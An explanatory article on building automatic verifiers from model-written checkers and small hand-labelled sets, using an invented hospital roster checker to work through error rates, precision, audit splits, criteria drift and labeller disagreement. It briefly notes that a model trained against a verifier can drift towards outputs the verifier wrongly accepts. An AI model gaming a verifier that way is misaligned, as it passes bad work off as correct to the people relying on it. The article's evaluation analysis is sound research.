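# Building automatic verifiers for a new domain from model-written checkers and a small hand-labelled set

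## Verifiers and the two ways they fail

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output for a task. Examples include a program that runs code against tests and an examiner with a marking scheme. Developers of language models depend on verifiers because a model that can produce a thousand answers to a question is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which are good. Mathematics and programming have had verifiers for years, since one can compare a final answer with an answer key or run the program. Most other work has no such procedure. No existing program reliably passes or fails a contract clause or a lesson plan, and paying experts to read every output is slow and expensive.

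One response is to have a language model write the missing verifier, though the model may be only partly capable at the task itself. The model proposes checking programs, tests, checklists or critiques, and people label a few hundred outputs by hand as correct or incorrect. The developer uses the labels to choose among the proposals and to measure how often the chosen one errs. Whether to trust the verifier depends on which errors it makes, how often it makes them, and what the developer does with the outputs it accepts.

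### What counts as a verifier, and what people use one for

A verifier is a binary classifier over pairs of task and output. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function V(x, r) that takes a problem x and a response r and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The task has to be part of the input because the same output can be right for one request and wrong for another. The generator is the model whose outputs the verifier checks. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which a verifier returns a score. Setting a threshold on that score turns it into an accept-or-reject decision.

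An executable checker is a verifier written as a program that returns pass or fail. It takes little compute to run, and a person can read it to find out what it tests. A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to act as a verifier. It can take on tasks that nobody knows how to express in code, but its verdict is a model's guess. Both are measured against an oracle, the source that the developer treats as the truth about correctness. The oracle is often a human expert. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe human judging as expensive, noisy and hard to scale, which is why an expert can label a few hundred outputs but not a few million.

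A program can also serve as an oracle. Lean, a language for formal proofs, settles whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement captures the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out this limit.

The simplest use of a verifier is to evaluate a model by running it on many tasks and reporting the share of outputs that pass. A developer can also sample several outputs for one task and keep one that the verifier accepts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that, with a perfect verifier, this method lets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, match a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family on two mathematics benchmarks. Developers filter training data in the same way on a larger scale, discarding the outputs the verifier rejects and training a model on the rest.

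The most demanding use is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Gupta and Joshi trace to the Tülu 3 training recipe. The model samples a group of responses to a prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes responses that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every response gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. The cycle repeats over many prompts with no human involved, so the model learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

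RLVR began with mathematics and code and has since spread to other subjects. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on college exam questions from subjects such as medicine, law and economics. The model averaged 24.2% accuracy when trained with rewards from exact matching of the final answer, and 31.2% with graded rewards from a model judge that saw an expert's reference answer. Strong judges agreed closely with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, above 0.81). But every question came with a reference answer, which makes verification much easier than in a new domain with no answer key and only a few hours of an expert's time.

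### Two errors and four numbers

A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong output (a false positive) or by rejecting a correct one (a false negative). A string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" produces a false negative. Gupta and Joshi cite an example of false positives, in which model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its J is zero, as is that of a coin toss. In RLVR, correct outputs earn an average reward equal to the TPR and wrong outputs earn one equal to the FPR, so J is the difference in average reward between correct and wrong outputs.

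A verifier's precision is the share of its accepted outputs that are correct. Someone about to use an accepted output wants to know the precision, but none of these numbers gives it. It depends on how good the generator is as well as on the verifier.

Suppose a hospital has a language model write monthly shift rosters from plain-language requests. A ward manager asks for two nurses every night, nobody working more than three nights in a row, and Priya off on the 14th. No checker for such rosters exists, so the hospital builds one, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.04.

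Let p be the share of the model's rosters that are correct. Out of all rosters, a share p·TPR is correct and accepted, and a share (1−p)·FPR is wrong and accepted. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

On ordinary requests, say, 30% of the model's rosters are correct. Out of 1,000 rosters, the checker accepts 270 of the 300 correct ones and 28 of the 700 wrong ones, so its precision is 270/298, or about 91%. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time on harder requests, from short-staffed wards in the holidays, the checker accepts 45 of the 50 correct rosters and 38 of the 950 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 45/83, or about 54%. The checker still accepts 90% of correct rosters and 4% of wrong ones, but its acceptances are less trustworthy because far more of the rosters are wrong.

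Real verifiers vary widely on both rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) pooled eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and found that a single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls barely changed either rate, and acceptance rose by a slightly larger proportion for wrong answers than for correct ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so repeated calls are sometimes worthwhile. The table applies the precision formula to measured rates from several verifiers and, for comparison, to the invented roster checker.

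| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Precision at p = 30% | Precision at p = 5% | Source of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster checker | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 91% | 54% | invented |
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0.896 | 0 | 0.90 | 100% | 100% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 0.608 | 0.020 | 0.59 | 93% | 62% | Gupta and Joshi |
| A language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.50 | 52% | 12% | Gupta and Joshi |
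| Pooled model judges, MATH-500 | 0.931 | 0.507 | 0.42 | 44% | 9% | *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* |

AceMath-7B-RM has a much lower J than the roster checker because it rejects 39.2% of correct responses, but its precision is higher. (The wrong answers in its test were synthetic corruptions, so it may miss natural mistakes more often.) Rewriting the formula as odds shows why: the odds that an accepted output is correct equal p/(1−p) multiplied by TPR/FPR. The ratio TPR/FPR is 22.5 for the roster checker and about 30 for AceMath-7B-RM. A developer who can easily sample more outputs and wants a clean training set should look at this ratio and accept losing more correct ones. On the hard rosters, raising the TPR to 1.00 would lift precision only from 54% to 57%, whereas halving the FPR would lift it to 70%.

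The same arithmetic applies to deployed tools. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined verifiers that flag invented references in academic papers. Here the rare event is a bad reference, and a flag corresponds to acceptance in the roster example. When about 2% of references are invented, which the study treats as realistic for a publication venue, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best tools is correct. For the most aggressive tools, fewer than one in 35 is correct, even though they detect at least 87% of the inventions. Varying the base rate between 1% and 5% changed the precision of every tool but left their ranking almost unchanged, as the odds form predicts.

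Rejections, by contrast, become less reliable when most rosters are correct. If 90% are correct, the checker rejects 90 good rosters and 96 bad ones in every 1,000, so nearly half of its rejections are mistakes. Something similar seems to happen with answer checkers in mathematics. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation.

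The checker's errors also distort evaluation scores. On ordinary requests, the roster checker passes 29.8% of rosters when 30% are correct, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. On hard requests, it passes 8.3% when 5% are correct. A manager who compared the two pass rates would underestimate how much worse the model does on hard requests.

All of this holds TPR and FPR fixed while p changes, a simplification that probably makes the verifier look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers across 12 benchmarks. Judges recognised correct answers less reliably on harder problems. Their ability to catch wrong answers showed no steady trend with difficulty, but it dropped substantially as the generator got stronger, because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. These shifts can be large. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier, working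 without reference answers, that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest; its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the generator improved. If the roster checker rejected 49% of correct rosters on hard requests, its precision there would be 40% instead of 54%.

A single pair of error rates for a whole domain averages over cases that differ. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that a model judge of software patches was more lenient on easy issues. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, giving each issue its own error rates cut the paper's forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

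### Why a model that fails at a task can help check it

A model that gets 95% of hard rosters wrong may still be able to write a roster checker, because a checker can test the constraints one at a time. A roster has to satisfy them all at once, and fixing one violation can cause another. Moving Priya off the 14th leaves that night a nurse short, and the nurse who fills in may now be working a fourth night in a row. The test for three nights running is a loop over each nurse's month with a counter in it, and a model can write that loop without knowing how to build a roster that passes.

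Suppose a request contains 12 constraints and the model satisfies each with probability 0.8, independently. All 12 then hold in about 7% of rosters. If the same model writes a correct test for each constraint with probability 0.95, again independently, all 12 tests are correct on the first draft about 54% of the time. The developer can also read the tests separately, repair those that give wrong results on labelled examples, and reuse the sound ones for later requests, whereas the model has to satisfy every constraint again each time it writes a roster.

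Computer scientists know this asymmetry from the question of P versus NP, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier yields a generator, because one can propose candidates and test each in turn, so the gap between checking and generating is the amount of search needed. With a perfect checker, the hospital would need about 20 attempts per correct roster on the hard requests. With the imperfect one, it gets an accepted roster after about 12 attempts on average, but then has a 46% chance of posting a wrong one.

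Most experiments with language models have found a gap between checking answers and producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. Small models trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes learned to tell them apart without learning to produce valid ones.

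*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared checking with solving on frontier mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly, according to human annotators. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that approved every one of its own steps would have equal checking and solving rates. The result shows that the models did better than blanket approval, but not necessarily by much.

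Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are generally better verifiers. The relation was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty, flat on easy ones, and showed a threshold on hard ones. In some settings, GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model because neither helped much.

There are also tasks where verifying an answer is little easier than producing it. Suppose the ward manager asks for the roster that uses the fewest agency nurses. Checking that a roster is valid is still easy, but checking that no valid roster uses fewer agency nurses is in general about as hard as finding the best one. Sometimes a generator can supply a certificate that its answer is optimal. In convex optimisation, for example, a solution to the dual problem proves that no better answer exists, but scheduling problems seldom have short certificates.

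Questions with a single answer can be just as hard to verify. Checking a claimed total of the month's overtime hours means adding them up, which is the original task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) observes that when exactly one answer is correct, a single call to a perfect generator gives a perfect verifier. It also points out that generating can even be easier than verifying when many answers are acceptable, since a generator needs to produce only one of them, while a verifier has to judge every possible answer correctly. For example, most people could write a friendly note to go with the roster, but would find it harder to decide which of fifty such notes are friendly enough.

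The evidence for plain facts is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions earlier work that found no gap for one model on a set of factual questions. Its own experiments with synthetic facts found a gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

The gap helps only with search, not with a misunderstood request. For example, a request that says Priya is away on the 14th leaves unclear whether she may work the night shift that starts on the 13th and ends the next morning. A model that misreads the request when writing rosters may well misread it the same way when writing the checker, which will then pass rosters that the ward manager would reject. Errors that several models or checkers make on the same examples more often than expected by chance are called correlated errors, and easy checking does not remove them.

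### An older idea of checking, and the loop

Blum and Kannan gave an early statement of the idea, which they called program checking, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). In Blum's definition, as reproduced by Kompella and Adleman in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (1991), a checker receives a program P that supposedly solves some problem, an input I, and a confidence level k. If P is correct on every input, the checker must return "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. If P's answer on I is wrong, it must return "buggy" with at least that probability. If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, the definition allows either answer, so a valid checker may reject a correct output.

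Kompella and Adleman ask that a useful checker run much faster than any program for the problem. Without this requirement, the definition would allow a checker that runs a second program, known to be correct, and compares the answers, but anyone who had that program would not need P. Their example is modular exponentiation, the computation of a^b mod m on which RSA encryption rests. The checker first tests whether P is right on most exponents. It then picks a random f, gets P's answers for a^b, a^f and a^(b+f), and tests whether the first two multiply to the third. The checker's work grows with log log b, while the number of multiplications in the fastest known way of computing the power grows with log b.

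Blum's guarantee covers every program P, including one that an adversary wrote to fool the checker, but a verifier drafted by a language model has no guarantee that strong. Its FPR is an average over some collection of outputs, and a few labels give only an imprecise estimate of it. A model trained against the verifier can also shift towards outputs that the verifier misjudges.

Building a verifier for a new domain is a loop. The hospital would ask a language model to propose many candidate checkers for its rosters, and have experienced ward managers label a few hundred rosters as correct or incorrect. It would use one part of those labels, the development split, to discard bad candidates and repair promising ones, such as a checker that rejects a roster the managers know to be fine. It would keep the other part, the audit split, unseen until it had settled on a checker, and then use that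 split to estimate the checker's TPR and FPR. Because the audit labels played no part in choosing or repairing the checker, these estimates aren't biased in its favour. The hospital would then use the checker to screen rosters or to train the model that writes them. Once the rosters come from a better model, or the requests get harder, it would have the managers label a fresh sample and measure again, because p has changed and the error rates probably have too.

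## Labelling examples to settle what counts as correct

Nobody has written down everything that makes a roster correct, so the ward managers' labels are the closest thing the hospital has to a full definition. The hospital also uses these labels to measure how often a candidate checker is wrong. If it uses the same labelled rosters to define correctness and to test the checker, it will usually underestimate the checker's error rate.

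### Why one example cannot do both jobs

Suppose the hospital has 16 labelled rosters and 50 candidate checkers, each of which decides by tossing a coin. A candidate agrees with 8 of the labels on average, but there is about an 86% chance that the best of the 50 agrees with at least 12. If the hospital picks that one and scores it on the same 16 rosters, the hospital will report an accuracy of at least 75% for a checker that is right half the time. Real candidates are better than coin tosses, but choosing the best of many still inflates its score, especially with more candidates or fewer labels.

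Repairs cause the same problem. If a developer rewrites a checker until it stops rejecting one particular good roster, its success on that roster is weak evidence of how it will handle the next one. An audit example can therefore move into the development split once someone has learned from it, but it can't move back.

### From grades to checkers

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that builds a verifier from a developer's grades. EvalGen first gives GPT-4 the developer's prompt for the generator, and GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain language, such as a word limit or a ban on personal details. The developer edits the list and chooses whether a program or a model judge should test each criterion.

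GPT-4 then writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. An assertion is a pass-or-fail test, either a Python function or a prompt for a model judge. EvalGen runs each candidate on all the outputs and discards any candidate that crashes. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen then selects the assertion that agrees best with the grades, and the developer can cap how many good outputs the assertion may fail.

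The developer gives each output a single grade covering all the criteria. EvalGen takes a thumbs up to mean the output meets every criterion, so a candidate that fails the output drops in the ranking. A thumbs down is less informative because it doesn't identify which criterion the output broke.

The selected assertions form one verifier, which accepts an output only if every assertion passes. EvalGen's "coverage" is the share of bad outputs the verifier rejects, or 1 − FPR. Its "false failure rate" is the share of good outputs the verifier rejects, or 1 − TPR. Youden's J is therefore coverage minus the false failure rate. EvalGen ranks by "alignment", the harmonic mean of coverage and TPR, which is low whenever either is low.

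The paper compares EvalGen with an earlier system, *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), which infers criteria from the history of edits to the prompt instead of asking the developer for them. A developer who adds "don't mention race", for example, has probably seen an output that did. GPT-4 turns the edits into assertions, sometimes more than 50. SPADE then searches for the smallest set that catches enough of the labelled bad outputs without failing too many good ones. It has to evaluate the set as a whole because false failures add up across assertions. For a tool that suggests outfits, 67 assertions each failed at most 25% of the good outputs, but together they failed 88%.

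The two tasks in the comparison were extracting information from 84 doctor–patient conversations and writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all of these grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task. The table gives the results in the terms used here.

| Task | System | Grades used | Assertions | TPR | FPR | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
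| Medical | EvalGen | 16 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 74% |
| Medical | SPADE | 84 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 74% |
| Product | EvalGen | 16 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 70% |
| Product | SPADE | 100 | 9 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 55% |

On product descriptions, EvalGen accepted about half as many bad outputs as SPADE, with fewer than half the assertions. The researchers attribute this to having a human choose the criteria. SPADE had generated some unrealistic tests, such as a function that searched for phrases like "never order". On the medical task, both systems accepted 18 of the 27 bad outputs. Their precision was 74%, little better than the 68% they would have got by accepting everything.

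EvalGen took more human work than grading 16 outputs. The researchers supplied its criteria, and two of them had already graded every output. SPADE was scored on the same labels used to select its assertions, and EvalGen on all the outputs, including the 16 it had learned from, so neither score comes from an audit split.

### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The generator's task was to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. When asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the assertions matched their grades, the practitioners gave answers from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. The main reason for the low scores was that people were still unsure of their own criteria.

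The paper calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

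Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, saw something similar when 12 practitioners refined a model's scores for material such as patient records and job applications. The practitioners discovered their criteria gradually while reading outputs, and one wondered whether the list would ever be exhaustive. Both studies are small and share some authors, and in both the observation lasted less than an hour, so they provide good evidence that drift happens early on but little about when it stops.

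The EvalGen researchers doubt that the criteria would stop changing with more time, and compare grading to the work of courts, where new cases keep unsettling the criteria. That is probably too pessimistic for rosters, because most of their requirements come from contracts and staffing rules, which exist whether or not a manager has remembered them. The comparison with courts fits better when deciding whether a note to the staff is friendly enough.

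Suppose a manager has labelled 29 rosters, 9 as correct and 20 as incorrect. In the thirtieth, a nurse finishes a late shift at 21:30 and starts an early one at 07:00, and the manager realises that no rule requires eleven hours' rest between shifts. If she adds one, she only has to recheck the 9 rosters she labelled correct, because an extra requirement can't make an incorrect roster correct.

If she had relaxed a rule instead, only the grades of the 20 rejected rosters could change, and among those only the ones that broke no other rule. She could find them quickly if she had written down her reasons for each rejection, but if she had recorded only a thumbs-down, she would have to reread all 20. This is a good reason to let people grade each criterion separately, as some of EvalGen's users asked to do.

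The audit split needs new labels too, because figures computed from the old ones apply to a definition of "correct" that the hospital no longer uses. Suppose the split contains 200 rosters, and under the old criteria the checker accepted 54 of the 60 correct ones and 6 of the 140 wrong ones. Ten of the 60 turn out to break the rest rule, and the checker, which doesn't test for rest, had accepted 9 of those. After relabelling, it accepts 45 of 50 correct rosters and 15 of 150 wrong ones. Its TPR is still 90%, but its FPR has risen from 4% to 10% and its precision has fallen from 90% to 75%.

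If the manager noticed the rule in the development split, the hospital can add it to the written criteria, relabel both splits, repair the checker and still use the same audit rosters. Whoever relabels the audit rosters shouldn't see the checker's verdicts. If she noticed the rule while labelling the audit split, the relabelled rosters still give a fair estimate for the checker as it stands. But once the hospital adds a rest test to the checker because of what she saw, it needs a fresh audit sample, because it has fixed a failure that happened to turn up in this sample while equally common ones that didn't turn up remain.

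Finding such rules before the main labelling begins saves work. One of EvalGen's users thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 outputs first. That would help, but a flaw present in 5% of rosters would not appear in a batch of 20 about 36% of the time.

### Which outputs to label

For the audit split, the hospital should take a random sample of rosters that the intended generator has written for real requests. Rosters from an older model or from human schedulers would contain different mistakes. The sample size depends on how precisely the hospital wants to estimate the two rates.

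Attune, the tool that Chopra and colleagues built after their study, shows why the sampling matters. Users can replace scores they disagree with, and the tool tracks its accuracy on these corrected records as users refine its scoring rules. The records make a sensible development split but would make a bad audit split, because they come disproportionately from cases where the tool was wrong and users watch the accuracy figure while changing the rules.

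In the development split, the hospital can choose to label the most informative rosters. If two candidate checkers give the same verdict on 488 of 500 rosters, the hospital only needs to label the other 12 to find out which checker is more accurate on all 500.

Comparing outputs can also reveal requirements that a checklist omits. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers as constants. A checklist that tests only the numbers scores them equally, and its author may not think about whether the totals should update until they see the two attempts side by side.

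In one experiment, a system revised grading checklists by comparing attempts from three families of models. Reviewing agents judged 19 revisions to checklists that a single attempt had left unchanged, and rated 11 as improvements, 4 as neutral and 4 as harmful. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reviewers were themselves models and the system had validated the revisions on the same outputs that the study graded.

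One of the harmful kinds of revision accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Searching for disagreements can't expose an error that all the candidate checkers share. If none of them tests for rest between shifts, they won't disagree about rosters that break only that rule, so the development split also needs some randomly chosen rosters.

Random samples can lack examples of rare failures, so good checks can be lost when labels are used to choose which ones to keep. Shankar and colleagues point out that SPADE would discard a good test for a 200-word limit if every labelled output happened to be short enough. For a tool that writes customer emails, one of 24 candidate assertions caught all 55 labelled bad outputs, so the basic version of SPADE kept only that one. A second version, which also tries to keep assertions that could catch failures missing from the sample, kept 11.

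The hospital could instead take a correct roster and plant an error in it, for instance by moving a shift so that someone works four nights in a row. Planting an error is much easier than finding a subtle one, so even a weak model can produce these examples. The unaltered roster serves as a positive control, an output known to be correct. If the checker rejects it, the checker is too strict. Programmers similarly use deliberately faulty programs to strengthen their tests. Someone still has to confirm that the original was correct and that the change broke a rule.

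Planted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones when estimating the FPR. People and models can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and the checker tends to test for these already. For example, someone who has forgotten the rest rule won't plant a violation of it. A planted error may also make the roster inconsistent, such as when the total hours no longer match the shifts. The generator's own mistakes often come from misreading the request, and the resulting roster can be internally consistent. The hospital should use planted errors to test individual checks, and report those results separately from the FPR on natural rosters.

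### When labellers disagree

Two managers may label the same roster differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of such disagreement: lapses of attention, real differences in how people interpret the task, and having to choose one answer when they think several are reasonable. The paper proposes letting labellers mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

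Suppose a roster gives Priya the 14th off but has her working the night before. A manager may think her request could reasonably be read as either allowing or ruling out that night shift, but has to pick one reading if the form offers only "correct" and "incorrect". If managers tend to reject in such cases, a model judge that also rejects unclear cases will look more accurate than one that accepts them, even if the second judge makes fewer mistakes on clear cases. The paper's later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using labels that let raters mark more than one answer as reasonable.

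To find such cases, the hospital needs two independent labels on at least some rosters. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 model responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the model judge's. Where the experts agreed, the judge matched them in 84–96% of cases on most questions, but in only 44.9% on a question with four possible answers. Merging those four answers into two raised the figure to 85.2%. Items on which experts agree are probably easier than average, so these figures may overstate the judge's accuracy.

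Averaging the labels or taking a majority vote would hide the cause of a disagreement. If one manager overlooked a fourth night in a row, she can correct the label. If the two read a rule differently, whoever is responsible for the rosters should decide what it means, and the managers should relabel the affected rosters. If both readings remain reasonable, the hospital can mark the roster as indeterminate, leave it out of the TPR and FPR, and report how many it left out. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge (2025)* recommends always reporting how well the labellers agreed, partly because a developer can make a model look good by comparing it with weak labellers.

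Labels can be wrong even when nobody disagrees about them. In the *RubricCraft* experiment, the reviewing agents judged the benchmark's reference solution wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. If the hospital rechecks only the labels that a checker contradicts, every correction will improve the checker's score, so the hospital should also recheck a random sample of the labels that the checker agrees with.

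## Checking programs written by a model and selected with labels

The hospital can use a development split to choose among a model's draft checkers and to show the model each draft's errors. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) does both. Given outputs labelled correct or incorrect, it searches for a small set of Python functions that together accept the correct outputs and reject the others. EvalGen picks the best of several fixed assertions for each criterion, whereas AutoPyVerifier keeps rewriting its functions in response to their errors.

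### Search and repair

Each entry in the development set consists of a task, an output and a label. Each function takes the task, the output and some values extracted from them, such as a final answer, and returns true or false for one property. The set of functions normally accepts an output only if every function returns true, but the model may rewrite this rule too.

To start the search, a model reads the task description and labelled examples and proposes up to three sets of functions. The system scores each set against the labels, picks one to expand, and asks the model for up to three revisions of it. It stores all the sets in a directed acyclic graph, with arrows from each set to its revisions, so the search can return to an earlier set when a line of revisions stops improving.

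Each expansion takes two model calls. In the first, a "critic" reads the code and ten randomly chosen false positives and ten false negatives, then writes a diagnosis covering loopholes, overly tight restrictions, redundant checks, and information the functions lack. In the second, a "modifier" reads the diagnosis and the same examples, then writes the revised sets.

The system expands whichever set has the highest acquisition score:

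acquisition = F1 + α·√(log(1+T)/(1+t)) − β·(number of functions) + γ·feasibility

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. T is the number of expansions so far and t is how many of them started from this set, so the second term raises the score of sets that the search has rarely expanded. Feasibility is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the correct outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. It is included because F1 can be high even for a checker that accepts everything, reaching 0.82 if 70% of outputs are correct.

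Suppose the hospital has 200 development rosters, 60 of them correct, and the current set has two functions. One counts each nurse's consecutive nights, and the other requires exactly two nurses on every night. The critic receives a false positive, a roster that breaks the eleven-hour rest rule, which neither function tests. It also receives a false negative, a good roster with a third nurse on the 20th because a new starter is shadowing. The manager meant "two nurses every night" as a minimum.

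The critic's feedback is to change "exactly two" to "at least two" and add a rest test, which requires extracting shift start and finish times as a new value. The modifier returns three revisions. The table shows invented results, with α, β and γ all at 0.1 after one expansion.

| Set | Functions | Correct rosters accepted (of 60) | Wrong rosters accepted (of 140) | F1 | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
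| Current set | 2 | 45 | 21 | 0.714 | 0.673 |
| "At least two" | 2 | 57 | 24 | 0.809 | 0.792 |
| Rest test added | 3 | 45 | 7 | 0.804 | 0.687 |
| Both changes | 3 | 57 | 10 | 0.898 | 0.781 |

The set with both changes has the highest F1, but the search expands "at least two" next because each extra function carries a penalty of 0.1. When the search ends, the system returns the set with the highest F1 and uses size only to break ties. The size penalty therefore affects which sets the search expands more than which set the system returns.

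Some systems for programming contests have a model write the labelled examples too. *AutoCode* (2025) generates 40 test cases with expected verdicts for each problem, has a model write three candidate checkers, and keeps the one that does best on those cases. *CodeHacker* (2026) repairs checkers using both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, as AutoPyVerifier does. Because a model works out the right answers, CodeHacker uses only tiny inputs, requires step-by-step reasoning, and has a second model audit each example before it changes the checker. Having a model label the examples saves an expert's time but doesn't rule out correlated errors.

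### What the AutoPyVerifier scores measure

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested the system on four benchmarks: AIME (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), ComplexFuncBench (multi-step function calls, such as booking travel) and IFBench (following instructions). GPT-4.1 wrote the outputs, and each benchmark's own evaluator labelled them, so the experiment doesn't show how human labelling errors would affect the method. Five models took turns writing and repairing the checkers, with 20 expansions per search. The final sets had one to six functions.

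F1 rose by as much as 55.0 points over the first proposals. The table gives the scores for two of the five models, first on GPT-4.1's outputs and then, with no further search, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's.

| Benchmark | Labelled outputs | GPT-5.4's checkers, first → final | Same checkers on the other model's answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checkers, first → final | Same checkers on the other model's answers |
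|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 60 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 | 46.7 → 62.5 | 66.1 → 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 182 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 41.2 → 58.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 240 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |
| IFBench | 300 | 28.5 → 42.6 | 25.1 → 37.1 | 29.4 → 81.5 | 25.1 → 79.5 |

Several of the first proposals probably rejected every output, which makes the later gains look larger. GPT-4.1 solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems, so a checker that rejected all 60 answers would have an F1 of 0 at recognising correct answers and 77.6 at recognising wrong ones, an average of 38.8. Three of the five models started at exactly that score. The same calculation for ComplexFuncBench gives 27.7, the starting score of two models. The published figures therefore appear to average F1 over correct and wrong outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.8 on LiveCodeBench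 both before and after the search, within rounding of the score for rejecting everything.

The most striking failure in the table is on ComplexFuncBench, where GPT-5.4's checkers reached 85.1 on the outputs used in the search but stayed at 49.7 on the other model's answers. The checkers may have overfitted to GPT-4.1's outputs, but a checker that rejected everything would also score 49.7 if about 237 of the 240 answers were wrong. With only about three correct answers to recognise, both this result and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise to 74.3 would be weak evidence about transfer. The other three benchmarks give better evidence, and on those most of the improvement carried over to the other model's answers.

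All of these scores come from tasks used in the search. The second model answered the same problems, so a function that happened to suit those 60 AIME problems would keep its advantage. Each final score is also the best of 27 combinations of α, β and γ, and each search could consider up to 63 sets, so the scores on the labels used for selection are probably too high, especially on AIME. To measure how such a checker handles new requests, a developer needs an audit split of different tasks.

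The checkers also improved GPT-4.1's accuracy when it used them as tools. It had to run at least one on its draft and could then revise before giving a final answer. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, from 39.0% to 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench, and from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench. These were again the tasks used in the search, and the AIME gain is four problems.

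### Model guesses inside a deterministic function

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call their functions deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same verdict. But many of those inputs come from a language model, which reads the task and the output before the functions run and fills in the fields they need. Any mistake the model makes can change the verdict.

In the final AIME checker, the main function compares the answer with a field called "reference_answer". The extraction prompt has no place for an answer key, so the model presumably has to solve the problem itself. If it leaves the field empty, the function rejects the answer. The LiveCodeBench checker reads a field for the number of sample tests passed, although its functions are not allowed to run code. Unless another component runs the tests, this number is a model's guess about what the program would do. Both checkers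 then have much the same weaknesses as a model judge, though the code makes them look more reliable.

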